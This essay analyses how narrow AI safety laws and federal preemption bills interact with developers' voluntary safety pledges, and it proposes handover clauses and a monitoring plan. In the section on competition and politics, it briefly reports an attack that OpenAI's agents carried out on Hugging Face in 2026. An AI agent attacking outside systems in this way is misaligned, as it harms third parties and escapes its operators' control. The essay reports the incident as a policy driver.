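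In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026), Anthropic says that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

Williams and Freund largely accept that reasoning, but they think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a believable warning to governments because Anthropic would have had to give something up. A report in which Anthropic calls the risk too high but defends the release would not get the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reporting that came with them. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development,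 which then encourages companies to loosen their commitments further.

Williams and Freund note in Anthropic's favour that the company lowered none of its existing safeguards. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and they prefer an honest revision to a promise the company would not have kept. That is a fair defence, but it also means that many people had relied on a promise that was weaker than it appeared.

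Anthropic said it weakened its promise because governments had done too little. It had hoped that by the time models became this dangerous, governments would be helping to put stronger safeguards in place. By that account, the lack of a broad law led to the change. Anthropic did not list SB 53 among its reasons, but this narrower law may still have made the change easier, since the company could point to a separate document that met its legal duties.

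Some duty to hold back a dangerous model also remains in Europe. Companies that signed the safety chapter of the EU Code, including Anthropic, agreed to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, though each company sets its own criteria for what is acceptable.

### Practices that grew without a clear legal duty

The February revision also created Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. They cover publicly released models and any internal model that poses significant extra risk, and they explain why the company decided to go ahead. Williams and Freund say no other developer does this in a structured way. SB 53 and the EU Code already call for somewhat similar reports to regulators, so the voluntary part is mainly publishing the reports and explaining the decisions.

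In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews of these reports and to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's version history (2026). The narrower conditions in the February text would seldom have triggered such a review.

The largest expansion of outside evaluators' access came that autumn. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's reports. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although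 OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Both arrangements go well beyond what SB 53 requires. OpenAI's also reverses an earlier weakening of its commitment to outside scrutiny. In April 2025, the company replaced a promise to keep enabling outside research and government access with a clause that left outside evaluation to its discretion. Zhu found no mention of the replacement in OpenAI's list of changes.

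The two companies' use of embedded evaluators was not purely voluntary. Both had signed the Joint Commitment in September, which calls for outside assessment, and the Illinois law that includes independent audits takes effect in January 2027. A developer that expects to need auditors has good reason to try some out first.

### Did measures outside the laws decline more than those inside?

If narrow laws cause companies to drop whatever the laws leave out, measures outside them should have declined more than measures inside them, and the difference should have grown once the laws applied. Suppose companies weakened 10% of both kinds of measure in the year before a law. In the following year they weaken 15% of the measures it requires and 30% of the others. The law's estimated effect is then

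(30 − 10) − (15 − 10) = 15 percentage points

As in the study of the soy pact, the subtraction removes any other influence, such as competition, that affects both kinds equally.

Nobody has published a comparison of how AI developers changed the measures the law covers and those it doesn't. Zhu gives the direction of changes before and after SB 53 took effect, but doesn't separate the two kinds of measure. Before 2026, 78% of changes weakened a commitment, compared with 72% afterwards. That seems to count against the idea that the law sped up the weakening, but the two periods include different companies. OpenAI appears only in the first, while Meta, Microsoft and Naver appear only in the second. Three developers have revisions in both.

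| Developer | Weakening changes before 2026 | Weakening changes in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 47 of 57 (82%) | 56 of 60 (93%) |
| Google DeepMind | 17 of 23 (74%) | 6 of 16 (38%) |
| xAI | 19 of 32 (59%) | 24 of 34 (71%) |
| These three together | 83 of 112 (74%) | 86 of 110 (78%) |
| All seven developers | 113 of 144 (78%) | 117 of 162 (72%) |

Among the same three developers, the share rose slightly, though this depends on the cut-off date. If xAI's framework of 30 December 2025 counts as a response to the law, its share was 64% before and 66% after. These differences are too small, and the revisions too few, to show an effect in either direction.

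Particular measures give a rough idea of what a proper comparison might find.

| Measure | Required by SB 53 or the EU rules? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Yes in California | Anthropic added a second document; Meta and xAI wrote new versions |
| Reviewing the framework | Yes, once a year | Microsoft went from twice a year to once |
| Security against state-backed thieves | No set level in California | Anthropic made it a recommendation |
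| Pausing without adequate safeguards | Not in California; partly under the EU Code | Anthropic dropped its general promise |
| Access for outside evaluators | Only a description in California; evaluations, with exceptions, under the EU Code | OpenAI weakened its promise in 2025; it and Anthropic expanded access in 2026 |
| Bounties for reporting flaws | Not in California; security flaws only under the EU Code | Anthropic still ran them in July 2026, including for jailbreaks |

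Companies kept the measures that the laws clearly require, in Microsoft's case at the legal minimum. They strengthened some of the measures that the laws omit or only partly cover, and weakened others. This gives the prediction some support, but the evidence is a few well-documented examples, mostly from Anthropic, which publishes more about its revisions than its rivals do.

A more basic problem with any such comparison is that the measures in the laws were cheaper for developers and better established from the start. Legislators in California and New York set out to make existing industry practice compulsory, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis of developments up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had failed. The measures that became law would probably have survived better than a promise to pause even if California had not passed its law.

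### Competition, politics and the 2026 incidents

Competition explains the weaker limits on releasing models better than the new laws do. Anthropic widened its exception for rivals in October 2024. In April 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's version 3.0, released in September 2025, let the company consider how much risk a model added beyond what competitors' models already posed. All three changes came before SB 53 took effect, and each refers to competitors.

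Politics probably also mattered. When FedScoop asked what a second Trump administration would mean for the pledge, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution predicted less federal pressure on companies to act in the public interest. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thought companies would probably keep investing in most of the work. Both were partly right, since developers kept many practices but loosened the promises that might have delayed a product. Politics and competition are hard to separate, because a government that wants its companies to win a race makes each one more reluctant to slow down alone.

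Neither explanation accounts for the growth in outside access in late 2026, when competition was at least as intense. For OpenAI, a better explanation is its agents' attack on Hugging Face that July. OpenAI announced its embedded assessors in the same month that California sued it over the attack. Anthropic wasn't involved in the attack, but it had reason to expect harder questions from customers and legislators about its own agents. The attack also made another law more likely, and the economic models predict that companies make more voluntary effort when a new law becomes more likely.

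The Illinois law should provide a better test. If Anthropic and OpenAI adopted embedded evaluators mainly in response to the incident or to public pressure, they may reduce the evaluators' access as attention fades, even with the law in force. If they were preparing for compulsory audits, access should settle near what Illinois requires. The scope of the agreements and the number of evaluators would show the difference, provided both companies continue to publish them.

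## Writing a handover that keeps safety practices in place

A few extra sentences in a pledge, or in the law that follows it, would prevent many of the losses a narrower law can cause. The pledge is easier to improve because companies and the government can agree on its wording without a legislative vote.

### The 2023 clause, rewritten

In the White House text, the companies only "intend" their commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". A stronger clause could read:

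1. Each company will carry out every measure in this pledge until that measure ends under this clause.
2. A measure ends for a company six months after a federal law first obliges it to take the same measure, or one at least as protective, for the same models and risks. All other measures continue.
3. A review panel decides whether a law meets that test and publishes its reasons. The measure continues until the panel has decided.
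4. Where this pledge and a law both apply, the company follows the stricter requirement on each point. If it cannot lawfully follow both, it follows the law and announces the conflict.
5. At least 90 days before ending or reducing a measure, the company publishes what it did under the measure in the past year, what it will do instead, and why.
6. If a legislature repeals or weakens the law, or a court suspends it or strikes it down, so that it no longer meets the test, the measure applies again after 30 days.
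7. A company may replace a measure with another that the panel finds at least as protective. Every three years it may also withdraw from a measure, after giving notice under paragraph 5.

To compare the two versions, suppose Congress passes a law with four duties. The president signs it on 1 March 2027, and companies must comply from 1 March 2028.

- A developer's own staff must test each model for help with weapons and hacking.
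- Developers must store model weights securely, limit staff access to them and watch for insider threats.
- Developers must mark AI-made audio and images and offer a tool that detects the marks.
- Developers must report serious incidents to the government within 72 hours.

On 1 June 2029 a court strikes down the marking duty.

This law fully covers six of the 30 measures that Wang and colleagues found in the pledge: all three on weights and three of the four on marking. The testing duty does not fully cover any of the measures, because it gives outsiders no role and leaves out bias. The incident duty overlaps with the promise to share information, but a company could meet that duty without warning other developers.

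| Date | Old clause, as a company in a hurry reads it | Old clause, on the better reading | New clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027, the president signs | 0 measures in force | 30 | 30 |
| 1 March 2028, the duties begin | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 September 2028, six months later | 0 | 30 | 24 |
| 1 July 2029, 30 days after the ruling | 0 | 30 | 27 |

On its better reading, the old clause keeps more promises in force than the new one, because a law covering only four of the eight subjects ends none of them. A critic who accepts the new wording gives up six promises, but the law requires those six practices anyway. In return, no company can argue that the president's signature ended all 30 promises a year before anyone had to obey the law. The new clause is therefore a compromise that both sides could sign.

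### The case for and against each term

Ending the pledge item by item stops a law on one subject from releasing companies from promises on another. However, measures can depend on each other, and a law may achieve the same goal in a different way. If government experts tested every model for two months, also requiring companies to hire private testers might add little. Under paragraph 2, a law therefore has to be "at least as protective" as the promise it replaces, but not identical to it. This standard leaves more to the panel's judgement, and companies will push for a lenient interpretation.

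The companies, a federal agency and public-interest groups could each choose one member of the panel. Because a company stays bound until the panel decides, it has a reason to hand over the documents the panel needs. The main risk is that nobody funds the panel or appoints its members, which would leave companies bound to measures that a law had fully replaced.

"Whichever is stricter applies" can be unclear, because often neither rule is stricter overall. Suppose the pledge requires outsiders to test for three dangers over 14 days, and a law requires the company's own staff to test for five over 21 days. If the rules are compared point by point, the company must do both, but it does not have to give outsiders 21 days to test for five dangers, since neither text requires that. A drafter should include an example like this one, because a company and its critics could otherwise disagree in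 good faith about how the two rules combine.

Advance notice takes little effort and gives customers time to put the practice into their contracts. A company may object that the details would help attackers, so it should be able to give those details to the panel in confidence. Notice is much weaker if it comes after the change. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on the most advanced AI models, would give a large developer 30 days after a significant change to its safety framework to publish a justification. A hospital would then learn that outside testing had ended only after it was too late to object. Paragraph 5 also covers reductions, since a company might otherwise shorten its testing without notice.

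A transition period keeps the old practice running while the new regulator hires staff and companies file their first reports. Companies pay for some work twice during those months, and any fixed length is partly a guess, as the bargaining in Bangladesh showed. The transition could instead end when the regulator accepts a company's first report, but a slow regulator could then keep the company waiting for years. A fixed limit of six months with no extension is cruder but harder to exploit.

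A revival clause brings the pledged practices back if the law is repealed or struck down. However, a company that has cancelled its testing contract and reassigned the staff can't restore the programme in 30 days. For expensive practices, the clause could require companies to keep a small team and a standing contract for the first two years of the law. Because this costs money, it is worth asking for only where a gap of a few months would be dangerous.

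None of these terms makes a pledge enforceable, but a company can give them more force by copying them into its contracts with customers and, while SB 53 applies, into its safety framework. A promise that only a state can enforce may fail when federal law restrains the state, as the truck makers' promise did.

### What to put in the statute

A legislature can start by preventing the claim that its law has replaced the pledge:

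> Nothing in this Act ends a promise to take stricter safety measures, or prevents a developer from making or keeping one. This section does not exempt any agreement from competition or privacy law.

The first sentence cannot change what companies promised earlier, but it would be strong evidence that Congress did not think its law covered the same practices. In a federal law, it could also help a company fight a state that penalised stricter practices, as Mato Grosso did with the soy traders. The second sentence prevents companies from using a safety promise to justify a cartel or the unlimited scanning of private messages. The clause protects promises better than it protects the public, because every company remains free to drop a practice.

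#### A duty not to cut back

A *no-rollback duty* requires a firm to keep the protections it already has. Campaigners in Britain asked for one because of a safe harbour in the Online Safety Act 2023. The regulator, Ofcom, writes codes of practice under the Act, and this safe harbour means that a platform that takes the measures in a code counts as having met the related legal duty. The Online Safety Act Network, which brings together groups working on the law, objected that a platform already doing more than a code requires could cut back to that level and still comply.

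Such a duty also faces a serious objection, because a rule that froze every existing practice would preserve the useless ones. The Act requires measures in the codes to be proportionate and technically feasible. One rich platform's use of a practice does not show that it works or is worth the expense.

An older version of the duty, in European employment law, binds governments. The EU's 1999 rules on temporary contracts bar countries from using those rules as grounds for reducing the general protection of workers. Germany later let employers freely offer such contracts to workers aged 52 and over, down from 58. In *Mangold* (2005), the EU's Court of Justice found that this did not breach the no-rollback clause, because Germany had made the change to get older people into work, not to carry out the EU rules. The court objected to the German law for a different reason, age discrimination.

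An AI developer could use the same defence. It would say that it had stopped outside testing because of competition, or because the tests found nothing, and nobody could easily prove that the new law was the reason. A workable duty should therefore not depend on motive:

> For two years after this Act takes effect, a developer may not reduce a listed practice below its average level in the two years before the bill was introduced, unless the regulator agrees that a replacement protects the public at least as well.

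Averaging over a period before the bill's introduction makes it harder for companies to lower their baseline by cutting the practice early. The duty is limited to two years because it is unfair to companies that were already doing more. If Larkfield spends $900,000 a year on outside tests and its rival spends nothing, only Larkfield has to keep spending. Companies that expect this treatment have a reason to do less before the next law. A legislature should use the two years to choose a short list of practices to require of every company.

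#### Rewards and later duties

A law can also reward companies that do more than it requires. Larkfield's outside tests cost $900,000 a year but were worth only $400,000 to the company after the law. A reward worth more than the $500,000 difference, such as a lower registration fee, would make the tests worth keeping. The same reward for bounties would be wasted, because Larkfield pays for those anyway.

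Since 1982, American workplaces with exemplary safety programmes have been able to earn an exemption from routine federal inspections. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that some sites had stayed in the scheme after fatal accidents. A government that rewards AI developers for their safety practices should therefore make the reward depend on regular outside checks. It should not offer protection from lawsuits as the reward, because that would weaken another reason to be careful.

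Finally, the law can let a regulator add duties later. It should set a date by which the regulator must review each practice the law left out, and either require it or publish the reasons for not doing so. This maintains the threat of further regulation after the law passes, when economic models predict it will fade. Companies can fairly object that they won't know what the law will cost them, and a captured regulator could use the same power to weaken duties. Public consultation helps with both problems, and the legislature can let the regulator add to the statutory minimum but not go below it.

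The FRONTIER Act is flexible in only one direction. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise that threshold but not lower it. If better methods halved the computation needed to train a dangerous model, a developer could train one with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and fall outside the law. The bill requires the Under Secretary to take account of such advances and set the threshold to cover the models that present catastrophic risk, but the Under Secretary couldn't do this if it required a lower threshold. The bill does at least provide for yearly reviews of what safety frameworks must contain.

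### Federal floors and ceilings

A federal law that is narrower than a pledge may also displace broader state laws, which is called *preemption*. A *federal floor* sets a minimum and leaves stricter state rules in place, while a *federal ceiling* removes them. Under a ceiling, the new law may release companies from both the pledge and the overlapping state duty, removing two reasons to keep a practice.

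Members of Congress put forward four versions in 2026.

| Proposal | Effect on state law | When that effect ends | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June | Ceiling on laws about developing models | After three years | Discussion draft, replaced in part by the July bill |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Ceiling on three subjects to do with catastrophic risk | Never | With two House committees |
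| Senate draft, September | Would override state AI laws | Unknown | No published text |
| SAFE AI Act, November | Floor | Does not arise | Outline only |

#### From the June draft to the July bill

The June draft, released by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have stopped states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). An accompanying document from Trahan's office listed state laws it would override, including part of California's law on marking AI-made content. That law is the main reason to expect a large image generator available only in the United States to keep marking its output, and the draft would have removed at least some of it, even though the bill was about model safety.

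American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* points out that the line between developing a model and deploying it is also hard to draw. A developer may build a mark into the model during training or add it afterwards in an app, and the draft might have treated the two differently.

The three-year limit was the draft's best feature for anyone worried about a narrow law, because Congress would have had to act again to keep the states out. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that some of the federal duties would also have ended after three years, so the states would have recovered their powers just as those protections lapsed. Their old laws might then have applied again without a new vote, since nineteenth-century American courts held that state insolvency laws were only suspended while a federal bankruptcy act was in force.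 A displaced law therefore has a better chance of returning than a pledge that has ended.

After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors narrowed the bill's limits on state law, according to a release from Trahan carried by Capitol Releases. The July bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside auditing of how developers handle those risks, and incident reporting. State laws on marking images would survive because they are not about catastrophic risk. General laws that don't single out AI developers would also survive, which would protect most of the consumer and negligence claims that can still be brought after a pledge ends.

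The word "new" is ambiguous. It could mean obligations that a state adopts after the federal law, in which case SB 53 would stay in force. It more likely means any obligation beyond the federal ones, because the bill stops states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them. The section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan confirms this aim by naming the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples. Congress could avoid years of litigation by naming those laws in the bill.

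#### Where the July bill leaves a gap

The federal duties would be stronger than SB 53's. Every large developer would need a yearly independent audit of whether it follows its own framework. The very largest would also need a licensed outside body to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a ten-day breach could cost $10 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and help enforce the law. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) defended this arrangement in June because it would not leave the federal government as "a single point of failure".

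The ceiling on state law covers more than the federal duties do. It applies by subject, so a state may not require more disclosure about catastrophic risks even where federal law requires none. The word "issues" in the White House pledge has the same fault, but this ceiling would bind states permanently.

The ceiling also applies to every AI developer, while the main duties apply only to "large" ones, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI over three years. Under SB 53, a company that had $600 million in revenue last year, spent $900 million on AI over three years, and trained a sufficiently powerful model must publish and follow a safety framework. The federal law would not require this, and California no longer could. However, a company with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending would gain duties that SB 53 does not impose.

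The bill's dates create a second gap. It sets no separate starting date for the ceiling on state law, so states would lose their powers on the day it became law. Large developers would have at least a year to publish their safety frameworks and hire auditors. In the meantime, a developer that broke its published framework might face no fine under state or federal law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned of this danger in June, noting that Congress can displace state law at once but needs years to build testing methods and a supply of qualified assessors.

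The bill also gives employees no way to report violations, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. California's whistleblower protection may survive, since it concerns what employees report and the ceiling concerns what developers must disclose. A company could still argue that the internal reporting channel is part of how it manages catastrophic risk, so the bill should specify whether California's protection survives.

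Three changes would remove most of these gaps without abandoning a national standard:

> This section displaces a State requirement only for a developer that this Act requires to take the same measure or one at least as protective. It takes effect for each State requirement on the day the developer must comply with the federal measure that replaces that requirement. This section expires after three years unless Congress renews it, but the federal duties continue even if it expires.

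#### The Senate draft and the SAFE AI Act

Less is known about the Senate negotiations. Stan, citing Reuters, reports that developers would have a legal duty to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and that the government could block the release of some models, though companies could challenge such a decision in court. A power to block releases would be closer to Anthropic's old promise to pause than anything in SB 53. Whether that power would make up for losing state laws depends on who runs the tests, and the negotiators had not settled that.

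On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged the Senate to set a floor rather than trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. In separate proposals, Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts a narrow federal role but wants courts to resolve any doubt in favour of the states. It also opposes a safe harbour for companies that follow the federal rules.

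Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer chose a floor for their SAFE AI Act. In Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), they promise safety frameworks, incident reports, fines and emergency powers, while states could adopt stronger protections. Maloy, a Republican from Utah, specifically defended her state's freedom to set its own safeguards, so support for a floor is not confined to one party. The sponsors were still seeking comments on the text on 19 November, and the word "floor" in a press release is no substitute for a clause. A court would look for a sentence such as:

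> Nothing in this Act displaces a State law that gives greater protection.

The FRONTIER Act is only slightly further along. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill, H.R. 9925, was referred to two committees on 23 July, and lists no further action as of early September. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 dies, although its sponsors can reintroduce it. A company that cited one of these proposals as a reason to end its pledge in December 2026 would be relying on a bill that has not become law.

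### Objections from companies

Companies may refuse to sign a pledge that is hard to leave. Suppose sixteen developers would sign a loose pledge, and each has a 30% chance of still paying for outside tests three years after a law arrives. On average, 4.8 of them would still be paying. If a strict clause raises the chance to 80% but only five sign, the average falls to 4, and the public may be worse off. The strict clause is still better if those five build the most dangerous models. Paragraph 7 makes refusal less likely by letting a company withdraw from any measure every three years. This option also limits what the clause can achieve, because a company can wait for its next chance and then withdraw openly.

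Old measures can also become useless. A test that was hard for models in 2023 may provide no information in 2026, but a fixed list would require developers to keep running it. Paragraph 7 lets a company substitute something better, but developers could use it to replace a clear limit with a vague one, as xAI did with its limit on dishonesty. Before agreeing to a new test, the panel could ask the company to run both the old and new tests on the same model. If the new test misses a danger that the old one finds, the company would keep the old test.

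The complaint about duplicate duties is strongest when several governments regulate the same work. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents a uniform standard as the way to avoid a patchwork of state rules, and OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* makes a similar case. A federal minimum standard does allow fifty different sets of rules, but much of the waste comes from describing the same tests in different formats, on different dates, for different offices. A law can let a company file the same report everywhere and add a page for each state that requires more. That would save specialists' time without removing any tests. If two states' requirements are incompatible, a shared report doesn't help, and Congress has a good reason to choose one rule.

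### A monitoring plan

Even a well-drafted clause does little if nobody notices when a practice stops. Monitoring has to begin before the law applies, because nobody can reliably reconstruct two years later how many days outside testers spent with a model. New York and Illinois need monitoring now, since their main duties start on 1 January 2027.

Whoever runs the plan should first list the measures in the pledge and publish which ones the law requires, so that no one can reclassify a measure after seeing the results. Each practice then needs a metric and a check on quality, because companies can improve a metric without improving safety, as carmakers did with emissions tests.

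| Practice | What to count | What to check as well |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Working days with each model before release | Whether testers could switch off its safeguards, and what they found |
| Protecting weights | Staff with access | Whether a hired attack team could get in |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | Reports received and paid for | Whether unsafe behaviour qualifies, and how many faults the company fixed |
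| Public reports | Share of major models with a report on release day | Whether an expert could repeat the main tests |
| Safety framework | Numbers, deadlines and named testers in the text | Whether the company did what it wrote |

University researchers can check the public items. Two people should score each company separately, as Wang and colleagues did, and publish how often they disagreed. Checking the confidential items requires someone with access, such as an auditor or the outside evaluators who already work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Since those evaluators depend on the company for access, a regulator or a foundation should pay them, and companies should not be able to veto their figures.

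| Date | Task | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the duties start | Record at least the last three major models for each company | Researchers and evaluators |
| The day the duties start | Save every framework, pledge page and report | Researchers |
| Six months later | Look for vaguer wording, cancelled contracts and reassigned staff | Researchers and evaluators |
| One year later | Repeat every count and compare required with unrequired measures | An independent team |
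| Two years later | Repeat it again and recommend changes to the law | The team, with a published reply from the regulator |

The plan should also say in advance what result would call for action. For example, if a company's average testing time over three major releases falls below two-thirds of its baseline, the regulator could have to either propose a minimum for all developers or explain within 90 days why none is needed. For a company that used to allow 15 days, that means an average below 10. A single short test would not be enough, because the model may be only a small update to the last one. A low average might still have an innocent cause, such as faster testing tools, so the regulator should ask the testers as well as the company before it acts.
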